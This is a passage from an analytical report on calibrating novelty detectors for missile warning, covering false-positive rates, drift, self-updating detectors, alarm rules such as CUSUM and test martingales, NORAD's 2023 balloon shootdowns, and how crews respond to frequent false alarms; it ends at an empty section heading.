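The public tests closest to a warning centre's problem use synthetic-aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radar echoes. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained classifiers to recognise ten types of target and reject any other. One model trained on simulated images and 250 real ones had an AUROC of 0.912, and averaging 25 such models raised it to 0.952. Without the real images, a single model had an AUROC of 0.823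 and the average of 25 had 0.797. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.952 would catch fewer than one in ten unfamiliar inputs at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Flynn and colleagues chose their threshold by maximising the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which requires labelled examples of the unknown targets.

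*GEPC* (2026) treats radar images of empty sea as familiar and images containing ships as unfamiliar. One of its two results combines an AUROC of 0.853 with an FPR95 of zero. These can't both be right, because an FPR95 of zero means that 95% of unfamiliar inputs outscore every familiar one, which would make the AUROC at least 0.95. The other result is perfect on both measures, but its ship and empty-sea images came from different collections, so the detector may partly have been responding to differences between the collections.

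One earlier detector, described in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), separated small photographs of objects from larger photographs of celebrities by picking up blur. Its AUROC was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the small photographs to match the others, but fell to 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead. The paper's own detector scored from 0.671 to 0.996, depending on the pair of image collections.

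Research on acoustic drone detection reports its results in a more useful form. *EchoHawk* (2026) gives the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) sets its thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, then measures the false-positive rate again on recordings from other sources. These systems detect drones, not novelty, but a buyer of a novelty detector could ask for the same tests.

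Even the strictest of these rates, 1%, is 500 times the α that would give a 95% chance of no false flags in a year of NORAD's display conferences. No public test on infrared warning data is known.

### Calibrating on familiar data

A designer can set α without any examples of novelty, because familiar data is enough, as Bomatter and colleagues point out. The usual method is the conformal p-value, which works as follows:

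1. Set aside $m$ familiar inputs that played no part in training, and make no further changes to the detector.
2. Score all of them.
3. When a new input arrives, count how many of the $m$ calibration scores are at least as high as its score. Call this number $c$.
4. Calculate $p = (c+1)/(m+1)$.
5. Flag the input if $p \le \alpha$.

With 999 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, the detector flags a new input if no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If the new input is familiar and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten and being flagged. This holds for any distribution of scores.

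Software that gave every input a random score could still be calibrated to a false-positive rate (α) of exactly 1%, but it would detect only 1% of unfamiliar inputs. Calibration controls only the false-positive rate, so the detection rate has to be tested separately.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling a new familiar input among the calibration inputs would not change any of the probabilities. In practice, future familiar inputs have to resemble the calibration set.

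### How much data it takes

With $m$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a detector with fewer than 9,999 inputs can never flag anything at an α of 1 in 10,000. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest calibration score. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses the highest calibration score as the threshold for one of its detectors. A single unfamiliar rocket left in the calibration set by mistake could raise this threshold enough for the detector to miss the next one.

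The promised α is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the true rate with the actual set may be higher. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives an example with 1,500 calibration inputs and a nominal rate of 0.6%, where the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.96%. With 9,999 inputs and the highest score as the threshold, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, three times the nominal rate.

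By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate α is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean, independent inputs with no false flags. At 2,569 inputs a year, collecting them would take nearly 12 years. One false flag raises the requirement to about 47,000 inputs, or more than 18 years.

A busier data stream makes the test faster, but the same α then allows more false flags a year. At the Space Force's 78,000 potential missile events a year, 30,000 inputs would arrive in under five months, but an α of 1 in 10,000 would allow about eight false flags a year. The test needs $3/\alpha$ inputs, so at $N$ inputs a year it lasts $3/(N\alpha)$ years. Since $N\alpha$ is the expected number of false flags a year, a centre that will accept one false flag every four years needs about 12 years of data with no flags, whatever it counts as an input.

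Engineers could replay an archive in days instead of waiting for new inputs. But a 12-year archive would probably include data from sensors that the centre has since replaced or adjusted, and repeated views of one object would not count as independent inputs. Engineers also can't test the false-positive rate on inputs they used to choose the threshold.

### What benign drift does to the rate

Seasons, ageing sensors and new kinds of space launch make familiar data drift away from the calibration set. Once that happens, nothing guarantees that the false-positive rate will stay at α.

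In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, working mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured how much the false-positive rate can change. They trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle, with random noise added, and set a novelty threshold for an α of 1%. The ranges below cover four versions of the classifier and three settings of the detector.

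| Test images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same added noise | 1.0–1.7% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 45–94% |
| Real radar images of the same vehicles from similar angles | 9–33% |
| Real radar images of two of the vehicle types from a steeper angle | 65–96% |
| Photographs of household-sized objects, and pure noise | 100% |

A supplier who had run only the first and last of these tests would have reported perfect detection and a false-positive rate almost exactly equal to the promised α. On real images of the same vehicles, the rate was at least nine times too high. Those flags were arguably correct, since real images do differ from simulated ones, but a crew would still have had to deal with them. The classifiers still labelled many of the flagged images correctly, and Rainey and colleagues concluded that such flags are a poor guide to whether a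 classifier is failing. Their result matters for missile warning because a detector for mass attacks would have to learn largely from simulations.

Balachandran found a smaller effect across many more cases. He calibrated detectors on training data for an α of 10%, then tested them in 96 settings using images, text and documents. They flagged an average of 19.4% of later familiar data. Detectors calibrated on familiar data from the test set flagged 10.0%, so the method worked when its assumption held.

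The gap came mainly from a change in how widely the features varied. Correcting only their averages closed none of it. Correcting both the averages and the spread closed about 75%, but this required knowledge of the new data that a detector in service would lack. When Balachandran estimated the correction from incoming data, it closed about 38%.

The drift that nearly doubled the false-positive rate could multiply it far more at a stricter threshold. If familiar scores follow a normal distribution, and it widens just enough to raise a false-positive rate of 10% to 19.4%, it has become about 1.5 times as wide. A threshold set to flag 1 in 10,000 familiar inputs would then flag about 0.6% of them, 61 times the intended rate. On 2,567 familiar inputs a year, the detector would go from one false flag every four years to about 16 a year. Real scores are seldom normal, so the factor of 61 is only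 an illustration, but small changes in spread generally have the largest proportional effect on the false-positive rate in the extreme tail, where a warning centre would have to set its threshold.

### Detectors that update themselves

Balachandran found that learning from its own classifications can ruin a detector. This is a risk if the detector keeps learning in service to adapt to drift, because nobody labels the inputs it sees.

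The detectors whose performance suffered most kept a memory of examples classed as novel and gave higher scores to similar inputs. The software added a fixed share of each batch to this memory, taking the inputs that looked most novel. When real novelty is rare and comes in bursts, most batches contain none, but the software still adds its fixed share. Ordinary inputs from the edge of the familiar range then enter the memory, which raises the scores of similar ordinary inputs, so more of them are added.

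Balachandran modelled this as a feedback loop. If $\rho$ is the share of the "novel" memory that is actually familiar, the chance that the next addition is also familiar is about $0.048 + 0.947\rho$. The share stops rising when it equals that chance, at $\rho \approx 0.91$. In the tests with rare, bursty novelty, more than 90% of the memory was familiar, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163, or 0.114 in a repeat with fresh random seeds. The damage was worst when novelty was rarest. All 96 settings lost accuracy when 1% of inputs were novel, the lowest level tested, and a warning centre's share could well be lower still.

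The collapsed detectors tended to flag almost nothing, so an engineer who watched only the number of false flags might have thought they were improving.

Detectors that stored familiar-looking examples lost much less, about 0.026. Balachandran also built a version that checked each proposed addition to the memory against a fixed set of familiar data, which kept errors in the memory to about 11% or less in the main tests. But the memory then did not improve detection. The protected detector typically caught 11 percentage points fewer of the novel inputs than a detector that had no memory and could use its whole false-positive allowance on the original score. For a warning centre, this favours a detector that stays fixed until engineers recalibrate it on inputs that people have identified.

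### When drift and novelty look the same

No improvement to the updating rule can fully replace those identifications. Balachandran proves this by comparing two hypothetical cases in which the designer has an old set of familiar scores and a stream of new, unlabelled ones.

In one possible world, no inputs are novel, but benign drift has moved a share π of the familiar inputs above the old threshold. In another, the familiar data has not changed, but a share π of the inputs are novel, and their scores are distributed exactly like the top α of familiar scores. The two streams of scores look identical, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them the same way.

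Take a million inputs, with an α of 1 in 10,000 and a π of 1 in 1,000. In either world about 1,100 inputs exceed the old threshold: 1,000 that are drifted or novel, and about 100 familiar ones that would have exceeded it anyway. In the first world all 1,100 are familiar, and the detector may flag only 100 of them, so the threshold has to rise until about 9% remain above it. In the second world the threshold rises by the same amount, and the detector catches only 9% of the novel inputs. In general, the ceiling on the detection rate is

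$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

For the same π, tightening the limit on false flags, α, from 1% to 0.1% lowers the detection rate from 91% to 50%.

The ceiling applies only in the worst case, where the designer has no labels and insists on keeping the false-positive rate at α under any such drift, and the novel inputs score exactly like the most extreme familiar ones. A detector could exceed the ceiling if a weapon scored far above anything familiar, and Balachandran's detectors sometimes exceeded it in practice. Labels remove the ceiling, because someone who knows which inputs are novel can tell the two worlds apart. A warning centre may be able to get labels, since its crews already identify many of the launches they see.

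But an enemy has reason to bring about the worst case. In one test, Balachandran moved each novel input part of the way towards the nearest familiar one. Detection fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the inputs moved a quarter of the way, and to 4.1% at halfway, while the false-positive rate did not rise. A steady false-positive rate therefore does not show that the detector would catch a disguised weapon.

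Balachandran also offers a way to recalibrate without labels, by resetting the threshold from recent inputs and adding a margin for sampling error. In all 1,695 tests with noticeable drift, this method kept the false-positive rate below the nominal 10%. Its median detection rate was about two thirds that of a threshold set with labels.

The method would not work at a warning centre's rates. Its margin is roughly $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of recent inputs and $\eta$ is the accepted chance of failure. If the margin exceeds α, the method flags nothing. To avoid this with $\eta$ at 5% and α at 1 in 10,000, $n$ would have to be about 184 million, which would take some 72,000 years to collect at 2,569 inputs a year.

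### Monitoring for drift

Engineers can at least watch for drift with a monitor that compares each batch of recent inputs with a reference set. These monitors also raise false alarms, which Singh (2026) counted in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*. He ran five monitors for 30 simulated days on daily batches drawn from a fixed set of census records with 14 features, so that no drift occurred. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

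| Monitor | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

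The population stability index compares histograms. Singh used the usual alarm limit of 0.2 for every batch size, but with ten bins, chance alone gives an average index of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records. This average is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 14 features, at least one was therefore almost certain to exceed the limit by chance in a batch of 50.

A monitor may also raise few alarms because it is insensitive. Singh then added real drift by shifting the ages in the records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of each feature, raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift when the shift was largest, at 20 years. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features together, detected none of the shifts.

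Singh also tried the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The reasoning is sound, since 14 independent tests at 5% each would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. In his tables, the false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three monitors he applied it to, at every batch size, although his text says it cut false alarms substantially. The tables contain no detection results with the correction to support his statement that it reduced sensitivity. He gives the corrected limit as 0.007, but it should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

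The uncorrected counts are also lower than expected. One test a day at 5% should give about 1.5 alarms in 30 days, but none of the three averaged more than 0.6. Perhaps the software already applied a correction or a stricter limit in the "standard" runs. Singh's results are good evidence about the population stability index in small batches, but they don't show what the Bonferroni correction achieves.

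At 2,569 inputs a year, a warning centre would take four weeks to collect a batch of 200 and six weeks to collect a batch of 300, so a sensor fault could distort the scores for weeks before a monitor of this kind had enough data to test. Rules that add up evidence from one input to the next may respond sooner. Whichever monitor raises the alarm, someone will have to examine the inputs to find out whether a sensor is ageing or another country is testing something new.

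## Setting the threshold and the alarm rule

Once a designer has measured α at several possible thresholds, someone has to choose one. They can weight each kind of error by how much harm it does, or decide how many flags a crew can investigate in a shift and work back to α. The alarm rule can also require several observations instead of one, which removes many false flags but takes time that a warning centre may not have.

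### Pricing a miss against a false flag

Suppose that a false flag causes a loss $C_F$ and a missed unfamiliar input causes a loss $C_M$, measured in the same unit. If an input has a probability $q$ of being unfamiliar, the expected loss is $(1-q)C_F$ from flagging it and $qC_M$ from not flagging it. Flagging has the lower expected loss when the odds $q/(1-q)$ exceed $C_F/C_M$.

The odds depend on the base rate π and on the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which is how many times more common the input's score is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule the odds are $\Lambda \times \pi/(1-\pi)$, so the detector should flag the input when

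$$\Lambda > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

With two unfamiliar inputs in 2,569, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is about 1,284. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 1.3. The detector would then flag any input whose score was at least about 1.3 times as likely among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. An input right at the threshold would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unfamiliar.

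The table shows what happens at other prices. It assumes a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and normally distributed scores of equal width.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Threshold for Λ | α | Detection rate | False flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,284 | 0.007% | 30% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.09% | 57% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.8% | 81% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.3% | 94% | 109 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 15% | 99% | 394 |
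| 100,000 | 0.013 | 37% | 99.9% | 960 |

One reasonable person could easily judge a miss to be as bad as 100 false flags and another as bad as 10,000, and the second person's threshold would produce 20 times as many false flags. A wrong guess about the base rate can shift the threshold by a similar amount. If there are 20 unfamiliar inputs a year instead of two, treating a miss as being as bad as 1,000 false flags gives the threshold that the table shows for 10,000.

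The harm from a miss is hard to estimate because nearly all misses in peacetime are harmless. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year and it would arrive as one unfamiliar input, about 1 unfamiliar input in 200 belongs to an attack. If the average miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags and the other misses do no harm, missing the attack is as bad as 200,000 false flags. Many people would consider it far worse. But without a novelty flag, the sensors still report the missile, the classifier may label it correctly, and radars check the report minutes later. The relevant harm is only what results because nobody warned the crew to distrust the label, and no known study has measured that.

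The harm from a false flag isn't fixed either. The formula counts the 300th false flag of the year as no worse than the first, but a crew that has come to distrust the alarm may handle every later flag worse.

The likelihood ratio is partly a guess too, because the designer has to assume how unrecorded weapons would score.

The formula is good at showing which way the threshold should move when circumstances change. If relations collapse and the chance of an attack in the coming week rises to 1%, the expected loss from misses that week is about 52 times what it was at 1% a year, so the threshold should fall by the same factor. The detector in the table would then flag about 30% of familiar inputs, or 15 a week instead of two. The formula doesn't consider whether a crew should have to deal with seven times as many false flags when the danger is greatest.

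### Starting from the crew's time

A flag budget is the number of flags that a crew can investigate properly in one shift. If the budget is $B$ flags, the crew can expect $U$ flags on unfamiliar inputs, and the detector scores $N$ familiar inputs per shift, then

$$\alpha = \frac{B-U}{N}$$

With 12-hour shifts, a budget of one flag per shift, and a $U$ small enough to ignore, α can be at most one divided by the number of inputs per shift. The Space Force's 78,000 potential missile events a year come to 107 per shift, so α can be 0.94%. A detector that makes one judgement per second scores 43,200 inputs per shift, so α has to be 1 in 43,200. NORAD's display conferences came to 3.5 per shift, which would allow an α of 28%.

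No one would want an alarm that sounded for 28% of ordinary inputs, even if the crew had time to check them all. For inputs that have already passed heavy screening, the budget should therefore be the number of flags a crew will keep taking seriously, which may be much smaller than the number it can check. Published limits on alarms per operator in industrial control rooms offer a starting point.

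A budget also has to allow for shifts with more false flags than average. If false flags are independent and average one per shift, three or more will arrive in 8% of shifts, or about 59 shifts a year. If a crew can cope with two but not three, the average would have to be about 0.44 per shift to keep overloaded shifts down to 1% of the total. It would have to be lower still if flags came in clusters.

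A budget is useful because people can measure what goes into it. A supervisor can time an investigation and count the inputs, and nobody has to put a price on a missed missile. The buyer can also write the budget into a contract.

The weakness of a fixed budget is that it sets α without regard to danger. NORAD's display conferences rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1979 and 1980. Under a fixed budget, that increase in inputs alone would have lowered α from 1% to 0.41% and the detection rate of the detector in the table from 83% to 74%.

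The formula that weighs misses against false flags can be used to check a false-flag budget. An α of 1% on the conferences gives 26 false flags a year, and for this detector it is the right choice only if a miss is about 136 times as bad as a false flag. A commander who thinks the ratio is nearer 10,000 has a reason to pay for more staff or a better detector. For a warning centre, the budget seems the better starting point, because a designer can correct it after a few months of counting flags, while there may never be data to correct a guess about how bad a missed attack would be.

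### Requiring a second flag

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only if the detector flags the same object more than once. Suppose the detector flags 1% of familiar inputs at each look. If its errors are independent, the chance of two false flags in two looks is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If an input falsely flagged at the first look has a 50% chance of being flagged again at the second, the chance of two false flags is 0.5%, and the rule removes only half of the false alarms.

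Errors on one track do tend to repeat, since successive looks at the same object are much alike.

The difference grows over a long track, since any two consecutive flags will set off the alarm. Over 30 looks with independent errors, 26% of familiar tracks would get at least one flag, but only 0.3% would get two in a row. If half of all false flags are followed by another, about 7% would get two in a row. The crew would then see about 25 times as many false alarms as a supplier who assumed independence had promised. The designer can avoid this mistake by counting repeated flags on recorded tracks.

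Requiring persistence also lowers the detection rate. A detector that flags an unfamiliar object in 90% of looks will flag it twice in a row 81% of the time, if misses are independent. Requiring two flags in three looks instead raises the detection rate to 97%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.03%.

Each extra look takes time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach North America from Russia, and a missile from a submarine close offshore could arrive in around ten minutes. If the sensor looks every ten seconds, waiting for a second flag adds ten seconds, which is short compared with either flight time. A flag from a different kind of sensor would be better evidence than a second flag from the same one, since a radar is unlikely to share an infrared camera's errors, but the radar may not see the missile for several minutes.

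Computer security has the same base-rate problem, but defenders usually have more time to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best wait before acting on a signal, along with a simpler rule. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. This supports calculating the wait instead of setting it by habit. The best wait for a warning centre would be much shorter, because operators cannot watch a missile for hours as they often can an intruder.

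### Adding up weaker signs with CUSUM

A persistence rule ignores scores that fall just short of the threshold, however many there are. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest score, measured in standard deviations above the familiar average, and $k$ is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero in ordinary conditions. The alarm sounds when $C_n$ exceeds a limit $h$.

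With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the scores 0.2, 1.1, −0.4, 1.9, 2.3, 1.6 and 2.0 produce totals of 0, 0.6, 0, 1.4, 3.2, 4.3 and 5.8, so the alarm sounds at the seventh input. About 1 familiar input in 100 scores above 2.3, so none of these scores is remarkable by itself.

Engineers measure CUSUM's performance by its average run length, the average number of inputs before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. For independent normal scores, these settings give an average of about 930 inputs between false alarms. If the average score then rises by one standard deviation, the alarm sounds after about 10 more inputs. A threshold on single scores with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 inputs to detect the same rise.

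CUSUM is slower than a single threshold to detect a large change. If scores jump by four standard deviations, CUSUM needs about two inputs to raise an alarm, whereas the single threshold usually raises one on the first. CUSUM is therefore better for detecting a fault or drift that makes many inputs slightly odd than for detecting one very odd missile.

At the pace of NORAD's conferences, about seven a day, a delay of 10 inputs is about a day and a half, whereas a batch-based drift monitor would need weeks. Raising $h$ to 8.3 lengthens the average time between false alarms from four months to ten years, but increases the delay only from 10 inputs to 17.

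Within one track, the delay matters more. At ten seconds per look, 17 looks take nearly three minutes, and a long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. The looks also aren't independent. A familiar missile that is consistently one standard deviation brighter than average would raise the CUSUM total at every look and probably cause a false alarm before its engines burned out.

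If a detector's average run length is ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in the first year, 63% in ten years and 95% in thirty. A buyer can easily misread the average as a guarantee of ten years without a false alarm.

### Limiting false alarms over the whole period of use

A test martingale limits the chance that a false alarm will ever occur, however long the detector stays in service. It works like a series of bets against the claim that all the inputs are familiar.

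The gambler starts with a stake of 1. For each input, the software calculates a conformal p-value, which is small when the input looks strange, and multiplies the stake by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of what it was. For familiar inputs every p-value is equally likely, and the average multiplier is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{2\sqrt{p}} = 1$$

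The bet is therefore fair, and the expected stake stays at 1 as long as only familiar inputs arrive.

The alarm sounds if the stake reaches 100. Suppose the gambler stops at that point, and let $r$ be the chance of ever getting there. The expected stake is then at least $100r$, but a fair game cannot raise it above 1, so $r$ is at most 1%. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the detector is in service.

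The drawback is a delay that grows with the length of the quiet period. The expected stake of 1 is an average of a few very large stakes and many close to zero. After a year of 2,567 familiar inputs, the typical stake is about $10^{-215}$. Raising the alarm would then take 311 consecutive inputs with a p-value of 0.01, or about six weeks' worth.

Splitting the original stake among many gamblers, with one starting at each new input, solves most of this problem. If gambler number $j$ gets $1/(j(j+1))$ of the stake, the shares add up to 1 and the 1% limit still holds. After a quiet year, the alarm needs at most 13 such inputs.

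The table compares this version with the other rules at NORAD's pace, for independent, normally distributed scores. "Strong change" means every score is at the level that only 1 familiar input in 100 reaches. "Weak change" means the average score rises by one standard deviation.

| Rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Inputs needed, strong change | Average inputs needed, weak change |
|---|---|---|---|
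| Two flags in a row, α = 1% | One every 4 years | 2 | 128 |
| CUSUM, $h = 5$ | One every 4 months | 3 | 10 |
| CUSUM, $h = 8.3$ | One every 10 years | 5 | 17 |
| Test martingale, new | At most a 1% chance, ever | 4 | About 13 |
| Test martingale, after a quiet year | At most a 1% chance, ever | Up to 13 | About 50 |
| Test martingale, after 30 quiet years | At most a 1% chance, ever | Up to 17 | About 60 |

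The guarantee also depends on conditions that a warning centre would struggle to meet. The software has to rank each input against all the earlier ones, because any peculiarity in a fixed calibration set would affect every p-value calculated from it. But this adds strange inputs to the reference data, which gradually makes similar inputs look normal. Benign drift also breaks the guarantee, as it does for a conformal threshold.

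A martingale also reacts poorly to one strange object. Taking a stake from 1 to 100 in a single step requires a p-value of 0.000025 or less, which is possible only with about 40,000 earlier inputs, or nearly 16 years of conferences. Like CUSUM, it is more useful to the engineers who maintain the detector than to the crew. For a single track in the few minutes after a launch, there is time for little more than a threshold on each score, perhaps with one confirming look.

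### NORAD loosens its filters

In February 2023 NORAD changed a filter setting on radars in service, with very public results. Air-defence radars pick up birds and weather as well as aircraft, so software discards returns that move slower than set limits, which NORAD calls velocity gates. In *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), a Department of Defense briefing, General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, explained that radar operators would see much more information without velocity gates.

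Scott Clancy, a former director of operations at NORAD, told Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues at PBS that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators. He gave the example of filtering out anything slower than 80 knots, though the real settings are not public. Such a limit makes sense if the expected threats are bombers and cruise missiles, which fly at hundreds of miles an hour, but it may also filter out a balloon drifting with the wind.

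The gates probably contributed to some misses. In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command and United States* (2023), the transcript of an earlier briefing, a reporter asked about four previous Chinese balloons. VanHerck replied that NORAD had not detected them, which he called a "domain awareness gap". Intelligence agencies had identified them afterwards by other means.

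Even the balloon that led to the change came to NORAD's attention through a tip. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) says that US Indo-Pacific Command alerted NORAD on 27 January 2023, when the balloon was north of the Aleutian Islands. It drifted across Alaska, Canada and the United States until a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Politicians in both countries complained that NORAD should have acted sooner.

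NORAD then adjusted the gates to pick up smaller and slower objects. According to openparliament.ca, its deputy commander told Canadian members of parliament that a lower filter risks more false contacts, such as birds or dust in the wind. A reporter asked VanHerck why NORAD had not changed the gates the previous August, when US officials briefed Congress on Chinese balloons. He said NORAD had not seen a need. In terms of the cost formula, NORAD's estimates of how common such balloons were and how harmful a miss would be had both gone up.

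Fighters shot down three more objects, one off northern Alaska on 10 February, one over the Yukon on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. VanHerck believed that NORAD had never used force against an airborne object over the United States or Canada before, apart from the Chinese balloon a week earlier.

On the evening of 11 February, fighters searched for the third object over Montana without finding it, radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object. A rule requiring several consecutive detections might have discarded that contact.

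Officials did not think any of the three objects was a military threat. White House spokesman John Kirby said the objects showed no sign of signals, propulsion or a crew. The President ordered them shot down because they were a hazard to airliners and nobody could rule out surveillance.

### What the three objects turned out to be

All three objects were probably harmless balloons, although the governments have never officially identified them. The evidence is strongest for the one shot down over Lake Huron. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s Over Lake* (Trevithick, 2026) describes infrared video, released by the US military in May 2026, in which a roughly spherical object with a line hanging below it bursts like a balloon. CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron* reports that police found a module from a company that sells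 weather-monitoring equipment on the lake's shore in March 2023. A police email obtained by the broadcaster called the module's connection with the shoot-down uncertain. A Canadian air force document suggested that the object was a weather balloon launched in Michigan.

The Yukon object may have belonged to an Illinois hobby club. One of the club's balloons, silvery and 32 inches across, last transmitted its position near south-western Alaska and was due to drift over the Yukon. Scientific American calls the evidence circumstantial, and the club said there was too little evidence to decide. Searchers never found the wreckage. An internal Canadian military email described a cylinder with a package on a 20-foot wire, which only loosely matches a small foil balloon.

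Searchers also found nothing off Alaska, and less is known about that object than about the other two. Trevithick reports that Sean Kirkpatrick, former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three were balloons.

If that is right, the objects were equivalent to nuisance flags. The radars had detected real things that were unfamiliar to the crews but called for no attack. A persistence rule would not have helped, because the radars would have detected a balloon again at every look. Clancy took persistence as a bad sign, telling Nawaz and colleagues that weather balloons soon come down, whereas some of these objects had stayed up for days, which suggested intelligence gathering. But the Illinois club's balloon had been in the air for 124 days and was on its seventh trip around the world.

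The number of objects in the sky had probably changed very little. Good Morning America (2023) reported that President Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase, and that the military was seeing more objects partly because of the radar changes. This is good evidence that a looser filter can produce a run of unexplained detections within days, and that few objects had been detected earlier partly because the filter had removed them.

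This episode is much weaker evidence of the effect's size. NORAD changed the gates and the radar gain while its operators were also on heightened alert, so nobody can separate the contributions. It has not published the number of tracks before and after, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate. Leaders also still had to decide whether to shoot. NORAD had sent fighters after unexplained radar tracks for years, and VanHerck said that some turned out to be birds or weather while others remained unexplained. In February 2023 leaders had just faced a week of criticism for waiting, and they might have let the same three objects drift by a month earlier.

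A velocity gate is also much cruder than a novelty detector, because it discards slow objects whether or not similar ones have been seen before. A novelty detector placed after such a gate would never have scored the balloons, so its threshold would have made no difference.

Schogol (2024) reports in *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups* that NORAD was detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, though it could not say how many small balloons were in the air over North America. That is nearly one per 12-hour shift, so a detector that flagged each of them would use up most of a limit of one flag per shift, even if it made no errors. NORAD staff can now investigate many of these balloons with less effort by checking the websites where hobbyists track them. In April 2024 they identified one that way, confirmed it with the owner and sent no aircraft.

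## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

People who hear an alarm can act on it, ignore it or check it first. In laboratory experiments, their choice depends mainly on how often the alarm has been right, how easily they can check it and how much other work they have. Most of these experiments used alarms that were right at least one time in ten, but perhaps only 1 novelty flag in 3,000 would mark an attack.

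### Distrust, matching and delay

The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who argued in a 1984 book that each false alarm makes the next alarm less credible. People learn to distrust the system, just as the villagers stopped believing the boy who cried wolf.

Later researchers measured how people respond to alarms they have learned to doubt. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects. A 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reports the same pattern.

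Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all makes the right choice 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 25% of them is right only 62.5% of the time ($0.25^2 + 0.75^2$). Even if ignoring a true alarm is worse than responding to a false one, the expected score changes linearly with the share of alarms answered, so answering either all of them or none does at least as well as matching. Perhaps the best argument for matching is that someone who never responds may never find out that the alarms have improved.

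A group's average can also suggest that people match their response rate to an alarm's accuracy when few of them do. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang, 2023), 41 people steered a cursor while looking for human figures in drone photographs, with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. The average share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last, as if they were slowly approaching 70%. But by the last quarter, 16 people were obeying more than 90% of alarms unchecked and 15 were obeying fewer than 10%. Some of those 15 may have been checking nearly every alarm rather than ignoring it.

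People may also respond late. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment in which Getty and colleagues varied the share of true alarms. People mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the alarms were true, but clearly slowed down when 25% were.

### Alarms and silences

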